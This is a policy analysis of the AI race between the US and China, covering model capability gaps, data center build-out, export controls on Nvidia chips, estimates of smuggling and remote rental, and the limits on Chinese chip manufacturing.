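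Some claims about the gap between American and Chinese models have gone out of date within months. After Kimi K3 was released in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the lag had shrunk to weeks (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). By late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to as much as nine months, partly because of export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another. EconoTimes also reports that Z.ai's next model, expected in November, may not appear until 2027.

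As of late 2026, Chinese models seem to trail the leading models by three to five months, and the gap may well be growing. Chinese developers have kept it that short with much less compute, partly by making their models more efficient, as Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*.

Other countries are further behind, though the evidence is more limited and older. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk about Artificial Analysis's data, mentions notable contributions from France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3, which scored 134.9 on the ECI, compared with about 147 for OpenAI's o3, the leading American model at the time. American models had passed Mistral's score by September 2024, nearly eight months earlier. The eight-month gap is only a rough estimate,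 because the uncertainty range for Mistral's score is 125 to 136.

### Why a gap of 2.7% can be a lag of several months

In March 2026, the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 Arena points, or 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index (Fortune, 2026). This is the best-known figure for the gap, and it is much smaller than any of the lags above suggest.

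Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings that work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players has a meaning. A lead of 39 points corresponds to this chance of winning a vote, leaving ties aside:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56

People would therefore prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. This is a small advantage, but the 2.7% gap is almost useless for measuring it because the zero point of the ratings is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would reduce the gap to about 1.6% without changing the outcome of any vote.

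A small lead can take months to close because the leaders' ratings also rise slowly. The top American rating was a little over 1,300 in May 2023. In March 2026, a 39-point lead was 2.7%, so the top rating must have been between about 1,420 and 1,510, a rise of roughly 3.5 to 6 points a month. At that rate, 39 points is about six to eleven months of American progress, a range that includes Epoch AI's average of seven months. The ratings for 2023 and 2026 may not be fully comparable, but the conversion is good enough to show that the 39-point lead and the seven-month average do not conflict.

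Arena also mostly reflects ordinary conversations, and people often cannot tell which of two good answers came from the more capable model. The gap between models is likely to be larger on long, difficult tasks, which make up much of the Intelligence Index. On that index, Fable 5.2 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 19 points, or 29% of Fable 5.2's score.

Other percentages have the same problem. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6% for June 2026, down from 9% in May. In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures can show a trend if the method stays the same, but they don't measure the fraction of American capability that China lacks.

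### What open-weight release spreads

National counts of models do not show where people can run them. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, less than two weeks after introducing the model, so users abroad can adapt and run it without sending any data to China. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes open development and rapid deployment as central to China's AI strategy, whereas the leading American developers have concentrated on frontier models that need vast amounts of compute.

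The weights are of little use without enough chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each they take up 2.8 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

2,800 ÷ 80 = 35

Storing one copy of the model therefore takes 35 H100s, not counting the memory needed for users' requests. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would reduce this to 18, still more than many universities and small companies have. A country with no AI chips can use the model only through a data center in another country.

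Moonshot, which develops open-weight models, suspended new subscriptions in July 2026 because it was short of compute, according to *US-Chinese AI model*, a briefing from the Mexican university UDLAP. Once the weights were out, anyone with spare chips could offer the same model, so data centers in other countries could serve the users Moonshot had to turn away.

Open weights also don't usually give others the means to build the next model. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came out without their training code, and only 4 had fully open-source code. The training data and the developer's experience generally stay private too. A country that relies on downloaded weights therefore depends on a foreign company choosing to publish the next model.

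## The United States: how it came to host most AI compute

The United States hosts most of the world's AI compute mainly because American companies were the first large buyers of AI chips and had the profits to keep buying. Export controls have held China back but do not explain the US lead over allied countries. The lead also depends on chip factories in Taiwan.

### The build-out from 2020 to 2026

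In May 2020, Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs. Six years later, a site in Memphis had about 440,000 much faster chips.

Most of the growth came after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). As of May 2026, the hyperscalers' capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) was growing by about 70% a year. AI chips have also historically provided about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so the amount of compute that companies can buy grows faster than their budgets:

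1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

Companies installed 2.7 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. They may have moved more of their budgets into AI chips, or the chips may have improved faster than usual. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP.

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total, Meta about a tenth, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together a little over a third. The world's stock grew roughly eightfold over the same period, so the five companies had added about nine-tenths of their compute since early 2024.

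Many of the hyperscalers' chips serve other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates of how much compute the leading American developers used in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (million H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 |
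| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.55–0.7 |

These developers together used about 6.1 million H100e. If chips take three months to come into use after delivery, about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the time, and the developers used 38% of that total. Much of the rest ran cloud customers' work and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on sites such as Instagram. American companies therefore had profitable uses for AI chips besides frontier models.

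The largest sites are also American. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, ahead of Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site in Abilene. The Abilene site had 824 megawatts of IT power, about as much as the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2 could be ahead of New Carlisle.

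The five sites with the largest planned capacities are in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee. If their owners finish them on schedule in 2027 and 2028, they will have a combined 9.1 gigawatts of IT power, about 60% of the installed capacity of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's data in late 2026.

### Colossus 2

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how quickly a company can build at this scale. xAI, now called SpaceXAI and part of SpaceX, began clearing land in February 2025. By October it was running about 110,000 Nvidia chips there. It had added another 110,000 by April 2026 and another 220,000 by June.

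| Date | IT power (megawatts) | Compute (H100e) | Estimated cost (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 | 278,000 | 9.1 |
| April 2026 | 490 | 556,000 | 18.6 |
| June 2026 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 35.8 |
| Early 2027 (projected) | 1,531 | 1,824,000 | 58.0 |

These estimates come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which combines SpaceX's financial filing with satellite and drone images. The filing gives the number of chips and the power of their servers. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the site's visible cooling units could support about 850 megawatts of computing equipment and that its power supply could support about 900. Both figures are slightly below the 946 in the table, but well within the usual margin of error.

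SpaceXAI owns the chips and shares them with Anthropic and Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Anthropic began using the site in June 2026. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of Colossus 2 and all of the older Colossus 1, although it competes with SpaceXAI in developing models.

In September 2024, Colossus 1 became the largest AI data center in the world, with computing power equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips. Less than two years later, Colossus 2 had eleven times as much. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened.

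### Why the chips went to the United States

Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts in late 2023 and early 2024, partly to find out why the most advanced compute was in the United States. Five were researchers, three worked for hyperscalers and two worked on policy. The team found them through its own professional networks, and presents what it learned as possible explanations that still need testing.

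The best-supported explanation is early demand combined with economies of scale. One interviewee said that very few cloud customers do groundbreaking AI development, so a cloud company does better to concentrate its best chips in a few places than to spread them over many countries. The first large group of companies training big models was American, so those places were in the United States. Developers in other countries could then rent chips there, and their demand added to American capacity instead of creating capacity at home.

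If this is right, chips suited to inference should be spread more evenly, because distance matters more for some inference than for training. In Lehdonvirta and colleagues' October 2023 census of cloud regions, Nvidia's older V100 chips were more widespread than its newer ones, which fits this prediction. Japan, the United Kingdom and France, which all have substantial AI development, also had relatively modern chips. That fits too, although rules or political pressure to keep data in the country could have had the same effect.

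Another possible explanation is that new chips simply reach other countries later. One interviewee assumed that almost all GPUs go to North America first, but expected Europe to have significant clusters by then. Because compute grows so quickly, even a modest delay could produce a large gap. The United States has about four times as much AI compute as all other countries except China combined. If compute grows 3.3 times per year, those countries would look like this if they were following the American path with a delay of:

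ln 4 ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 1.2 years

A delay of about a year is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because imports elsewhere should then be growing as fast as American imports did a year earlier. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, by Federal Reserve economists de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), found that American imports of servers, graphics cards and related parts surged in 2024 and 2025, while the European Union's grew only slightly. These customs categories include ordinary computer equipment, which may hide some growth in Europe's AI imports, but the American surge is clear in the same categories.

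American buyers probably benefit from being close to chip designers. The interviews suggest that this advantage is commercial, because Nvidia's distribution network is strongest in its home country. Physical distance can't explain it, since most AI chips ship from Taiwan, which is much nearer to Japan than to Texas. Google and Amazon have an even closer connection because they design chips for their own data centers. The census left out Google's TPUs, so it probably understated the American advantage.

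Access to capital is a more important reason. The hyperscalers have paid for much of the build-out with profits from their existing businesses, and developers such as OpenAI have raised large sums from investors. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Few companies outside the United States and China could afford a site like Colossus 2. But access to capital mostly explains who owns the chips. American companies could have spent more of the money abroad, and the economies of scale help explain why they spent so much of it at home.

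The American electricity grid was large enough to support the build-out, as few allied countries' grids would have been. Grid size does not explain the lead over China, which generates about twice as much electricity. JPMorganChase lists vast energy infrastructure among China's strengths but still judges the United States to be ahead in deploying advanced compute.

Export controls help explain the gap with China. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, American restrictions on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to produce AI chips at scale. Software for Chinese chips is also less reliable and less well documented, which gives developers another reason to prefer Nvidia.

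Lehdonvirta and colleagues object that export controls cannot explain why countries other than China also had mostly older chips. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom were free to buy the newest ones. Their objection is convincing, and simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose that without the controls China would have had three times as much compute, or 30 units for every 72 in the United States and 18 elsewhere. If the extra 20 units were additional to the world's supply, the American share would be:

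72 ÷ 120 = 60%

If instead the world's supply stayed the same and all 20 units came from the United States, the American share would be 52%. The United States would host most of the world's AI compute in both cases.

### The dependence on Taiwan

TSMC makes nearly all the chips that American AI companies need, mostly in Taiwan. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* points out that China depended on TSMC to a similar extent until recent years. As of January 2026, 94% of American GPU imports came from Taiwan, according to Chmura.

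That figure covers only some of the GPUs that enter the country. De Soyres and colleagues note that recorded GPU imports are far smaller than TSMC's production would suggest, probably because many GPUs arrive inside servers or on graphics cards. Mexico assembles much of this equipment for the American market, using many parts from Taiwan. Trade statistics can therefore count a server as Mexican even if its most important chips were made in Taiwan.

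Taiwan depends on American buyers too. In the second quarter of 2025, its AI-related exports to the United States equaled roughly 14% of its GDP.

A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would be extremely expensive for both countries. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that it would cost the world economy $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global GDP. American data centers would keep running on the chips they already had but could add very few new ones. At recent growth rates, a year without new chips would leave the United States with less than half the compute it would otherwise have had.

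Some analysts think dependence on Taiwan's chips makes war less likely. They call the island's chip industry a "silicon shield" because it gives other countries a reason to protect Taiwan. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that closer cooperation on chips could strengthen the shield by giving the United States a greater interest in Taiwan's security. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington use the dependence to make a business case for stability, including to Beijing.

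Domino Theory is more pessimistic. It describes a cycle in which each government sees the other's defensive measures as aggressive and responds to them. The American policy of moving chip production to the United States reduces the damage a war would do to American AI, but it also weakens one of the reasons to prevent the war.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as that of the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and used the results to model a shock in Taiwan and a separation of the two economies.

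Input-output tables are useful because much of an industry's dependence on chips is indirect. Suppose a carmaker spends $2 on chips for every $100 of cars it sells. It also spends $10 on electronic parts, and the makers of those parts spend 30% of their revenue on chips. The carmaker's total exposure, per $100 of sales, is:

$2 + (0.30 × $10) = $5

The standard method extends this calculation to all industries and all stages of supply. If A is a table of the inputs each industry needs per dollar of output, the total inputs are A + A² + A³ and so on, where each term adds another stage of suppliers. A researcher can then reduce the supply of Taiwanese chips in the model and see which industries in each country lose inputs. Simple versions assume companies cannot switch to other inputs, so they tend to overstate the damage from a long disruption.

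The 2.7 estimate is for chips in general, and China's large electronics industry probably accounts for much of it, so it does not show that Chinese AI data centers are more exposed than American ones. American AI data centers could be more exposed to a shock limited to Taiwan, since Nvidia, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC, while Huawei gets its AI chips from a separate manufacturing chain.

Producing more chips in the United States would still leave American chipmakers partly dependent on foreign suppliers. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China supplies more than 5% of their equipment and materials and has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) argues that self-sufficiency is unrealistic and recommends finding alternative suppliers in advance, keeping reserves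 of minerals and investing in selected parts of the supply chain.

### What could slow the build-out

Power is the most immediate constraint on individual sites, because a large data center can be ready before the local grid can supply it. SpaceXAI avoided some of the wait for grid power at Colossus 2 by installing natural gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests that the company may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval.

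Generating power near the site can make local opposition worse. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it intended to sue xAI, alleging that the company was running gas turbines at Colossus 1 without the required permits. Residents near other data centers have objected to noise, water use and the possible effect on electricity prices.

So far, these obstacles have not stopped the largest projects. Colossus 2 quadrupled its computing capacity in the eight months to June 2026. However, it is not typical, because it became one of the world's largest sites partly by getting power unusually quickly. A company with less money, or in a state with slower permits, could wait much longer for power.

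Financing could slow the whole industry at once. By May 2026, capital spending was consuming most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. If it took 80% of profits in one year, another 70% increase would bring it to 136% of that year's profits:

0.80 × 1.7 = 1.36

Profits would then have to grow by 36% to cover the spending. Otherwise the companies would need to borrow more, use their savings or build more slowly.

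Much of the return on this spending depends on rent from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their revenue has grown very quickly, with Anthropic's rising from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies started with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled theirs each year while the world total tripled, they would be using about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry more than doubled its spending every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

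A slowdown in spending would not by itself end the American lead. Installed chips would keep working, and even constant spending would add to the stock for years. Other countries would catch up only if they kept investing while American companies cut back, but many data centers in those countries depend on the same American companies for money and chips.

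## US export controls and China's access to foreign chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies still get access to foreign chips by buying them under US licenses, buying smuggled ones, and renting them in other countries. In 2026, the Chinese government limited licensed sales more than the US did, keeping out most of the chips that the US was willing to let Nvidia sell.

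### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules. The rules cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because making them requires American technology.

The October 2022 rule barred sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, as McGuire explains in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. BIS measures a chip's computing power with a score called total processing performance:

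score = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16, or about 5,000. The rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was as fast as an H100 at arithmetic but had slower connections to other chips, so Nvidia could sell it legally.

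In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test, which brought the H800 under the controls. It also set lower limits for chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area of silicon, and it extended the license requirements to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and to about 40 more countries. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has fast memory but only about 15% of an H100's computing speed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China imported about 1.5 million H20s, worth almost $18 billion, before new restrictions in April 2025. Together, those chips had as much computing power as 220,000 H100s.

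| Chip | Score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Legal until October 2023, then restricted |
| H20 | 2,400 | Legal until April 2025, then only with a license |
| H200 | 15,800 | Restricted until January 2026, then possible with a license |
| B200 | 36,000 | Restricted since its release |

In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, BIS published a rule that sorted all countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off. Most countries, including India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, were in the middle tier. Each of them could import chips with a combined score of 790 million through 2027, which is equivalent to:

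790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

This was half of what Colossus 1 alone had in September 2024. Companies could get special authorization for larger projects, but an American cloud company with that authorization could place no more than 7% of its AI compute in any one middle-tier country.

The caps never directly affected anyone's purchases. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, just before most of its requirements were due to start. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew it in November 2026 as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the government never enforced the tiers.

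In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license to export the H20 chip to China, which halted sales. It lifted the restrictions in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip, and sales did not resume.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 with a rule that allows case-by-case licenses for chips up to the level of the H200 or AMD's MI325X. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the American think tank IFP, explains that exports may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States, and estimates that this would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. The chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, and the US government charges a 25% tariff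 on them.

Exporters must certify that their sales to China will not leave American customers with fewer chips. This is hard to show for newly made H200s, because they use the same scarce memory as the more advanced B200. IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast, the United States would lose more compute than China gained:

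0.75 × 2.3 ≈ 1.7 units lost for each unit gained

This assumes that memory makers cannot increase their output at all, so the real loss could be smaller. IFP found only weak evidence that selling H200s already in stock would take chips away from American buyers.

### How many H200s reached China

Licensed sales had probably brought between 30,000 and 90,000 H200s into mainland China by late 2026. The estimate is rough because Nvidia reported its sales in dollars and the reports of individual deliveries come from anonymous sources.

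By January 2026, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, far more than the 700,000 it had in stock. The US government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US license covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

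Nvidia H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If "several" means at least three, the total is about 30,000 or more.

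The upper figure comes from Nvidia's revenue. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25. Chinese buyers had reportedly placed orders at around $27,000 per chip:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

The true number is lower if the revenue includes other equipment or chips that had not yet reached the mainland. It is also unlikely to grow soon, because Nvidia said in November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more.

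Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a much larger number of chips, about 600,000 H200s, was in storage in Hong Kong, just outside the mainland. At $27,000 each, they would be worth $16 billion, nearly seven times the quarter's revenue, so Nvidia probably had not yet recorded most of them as sales. The stockpile could also be smaller than the sources believed, but their figure is plausible because IFP estimates that Nvidia had about 950,000 H200s available in March.

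American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the remaining obstacle for these chips was the Chinese government. In July, its officials had reportedly told companies they could buy limited quantities for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in all. The officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference.

US export controls are expensive for Chinese AI companies. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful but comply with the controls.

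McGuire, writing soon after the H200 decision, thought Beijing had most likely refused the H20 to get permission to buy better chips. That explanation fits the H20 better than the H200, because Beijing continued to restrict imports after Washington had approved the H200, a much better chip. This suggests that reducing dependence on American technology was a goal in itself.

### Two estimates of smuggling

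Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is at least seven times the compute China got from licensed H200s in 2026. Epoch AI made one estimate from evidence about chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain and another from evidence about the Chinese market. If both were accurate, their totals would be roughly the same, because smuggled chips are first diverted and then sold in China.

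The diversion estimate starts from allegations made in court cases and by journalists in 2024 and 2025. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nearly 90% of the compute. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI counts as about 141,000 H100e. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100e.

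Neither case proves that all these chips reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro chips did, and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's did. It then reduces the total by about 20% for inaccurate reports and divides by the fraction of smuggling that it thinks has come to light, with a median of about 25%. A simplified version of the calculation, which counts three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the rest, is:

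(0.75 × 141,000) + (0.5 × 111,000) + 30,000 ≈ 191,000

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's full model repeats the calculation many times with random values for each uncertain input. It gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. In the simplified version, a rate of 10% would give about 1.5 million H100e, and a rate of 80% about 190,000. There is little direct evidence on the rate, so Epoch AI based its median estimate of it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

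The market estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, most of them handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. These ranges are wide because journalists found vendors ranging from some with a few dozen chips a month to one that sold almost $400 million worth during the three-month H20 ban. Epoch AI also adds about a fifth to the total for chips that reach users without going through a dealer. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

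Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from both, with more weight on the diversion estimate. The combined range starts at 290,000, higher than either estimate's lower limit, because a low draw from one is usually averaged with a higher draw from the other. This makes sense only if the two estimates have mostly independent errors, which they probably don't, since some of the same chips may appear in both and both rely heavily on what journalists found. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat greater than the published range suggests.

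ChinaTalk's estimate for the same period was lower, at 452,000 H100e. It is only limited independent support for Epoch AI's estimate, because it builds on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank whose methods Epoch AI also adapted. The two estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

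Much of the growth in smuggled computing power also came from newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, while their total computing power tripled.

### What the Malaysian trade records show

China recorded $3.8 billion in server trade with Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion. Juniewicz finds the $3.2 billion difference consistent with large-scale smuggling, and this evidence does not depend on journalists or prosecutors.

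Smuggling could produce this pattern. Although the shipments break American rules, selling the chips is legal in China, so an importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. An exporter in Malaysia has more reason to hide them, especially since July 2025, when the government began requiring permits to export American AI chips. Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reports that exporters must give at least 30 days' notice.

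If the whole difference were smuggled AI servers with prices and chips like those in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, it would amount to about 180,000 to 210,000 H100 equivalents. That is around 30% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China.

But the two countries' records could also differ for innocent reasons:

- **Indirect shipments.** Customs agencies usually record imports by country of origin and exports by destination. If a company ships a Malaysian-made server to China through Singapore or Hong Kong, China may record it as coming from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore or Hong Kong.
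- **Classification.** One country may record a product as a server and the other as computer parts.
- **Goods in transit.** Malaysia may leave out goods that only pass through a port or free-trade zone.
- **Valuation and timing.** Import values usually include freight and insurance, and a shipment can leave in one year and arrive in the next.

Differences in valuation and timing are too small to explain much of a sixfold gap. Adding 10% to Malaysia's figure for freight and insurance, for example, would close only $0.06 billion of it. Indirect shipments are the most serious alternative explanation, which a researcher could test by checking whether Malaysia recorded unusually large server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong in the same years. The value per kilogram would also help identify AI servers, which are worth far more by weight than ordinary ones.

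Malaysian customs officers have found some smuggling of this kind. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million) at Kuala Lumpur's airport (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure in October. The paperwork for both shipments listed the servers as ordinary components. Together, the shipments were worth less than 1% of the $3.2 billion difference.

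C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced diverted chips through six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the extent of diversion. However, Malaysia's prime minister said in November 2026 that there was no indication Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of the country. The trade ministry was still checking customs records at the time and said it had not cleared the company of wrongdoing.

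Enforcement also depends on other governments' laws. As of June 2026, exporting AI chips to China without authorization was not a crime in Taiwan, although the government was considering new restrictions, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026).

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad that it could not legally import. US export rules controlled where the chips went and who owned them, but mostly not who used them over the internet. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in a foreign data center and bring the trained weights back to China.

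In March 2025, engineers from a Chinese company reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and bring the models back to China, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited by Fortune (2025). Malaysia's trade ministry began checking whether the engineers had broken any local law.

Rental is harder to measure than smuggling because it leaves no customs record and data centers rarely name their customers. The best-known figure is for Malaysia, where industry sources estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Malaysian regulations do not require data centers to identify their users, but Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers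 to 49% of their business.

This figure gives a rough upper limit on how much AI compute Chinese companies could have been renting in Malaysia. If all of that 0.7 gigawatts held AI chips and had as much compute per gigawatt as Colossus 2, it would amount to:

0.7 × 1.18 million ≈ 0.8 million H100e

That is slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. The real amount is probably much lower, because the capacity also includes ordinary servers and older AI chips. However, Chinese companies also rent compute in other countries.

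Almost all of this compute belonged to other companies. As of December 2025, McGuire had found no evidence of any data center outside China with a large cluster of AI chips that a Chinese company both owned and operated.

The BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this route. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data center operators must investigate who owns their customers. No license is required for compute used for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see.

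The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if exporters report the shipments. An American hyperscaler can therefore bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. All five countries were in the middle tier of the 2025 rule, so the government restored some control over third countries in the same document that abolished the tiers.

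The license requirements apply when someone exports chips or transfers them within a country, so they will probably affect new capacity more than chips that are already running. A Chinese company could keep renting older chips for some time, but it would fall further behind as its competitors moved to newer ones.

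## China's own chips and data centers

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese factories cannot get the most advanced chipmaking machines, and they make too little of the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese developers have still built models close to the frontier, partly by designing them to need less compute.

### What limits chip production

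An AI chip contains several pieces of silicon called dies. Logic dies do the calculations, and memory beside them supplies the data.

Huawei increasingly relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, for logic dies. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC therefore uses older machines that must print a fine pattern in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, about half the density of the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

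Defects are a bigger problem on large dies, because each additional square millimeter is another place where one can occur. Suppose 70% of phone-sized dies (137 mm²) work. At the same defect rate, the share of larger dies that work would be:

400 mm²: 0.70^(400/137) ≈ 35%

665 mm²: 0.70^(665/137) ≈ 18%

This probably explains why Huawei's newest chip is weaker than its last one. The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and many of the dies used in these chips reportedly came from TSMC despite the controls. The Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, has two dies of about 400 mm² each. It is about half as fast as an H100, while the 910C is about three-quarters as fast on paper.

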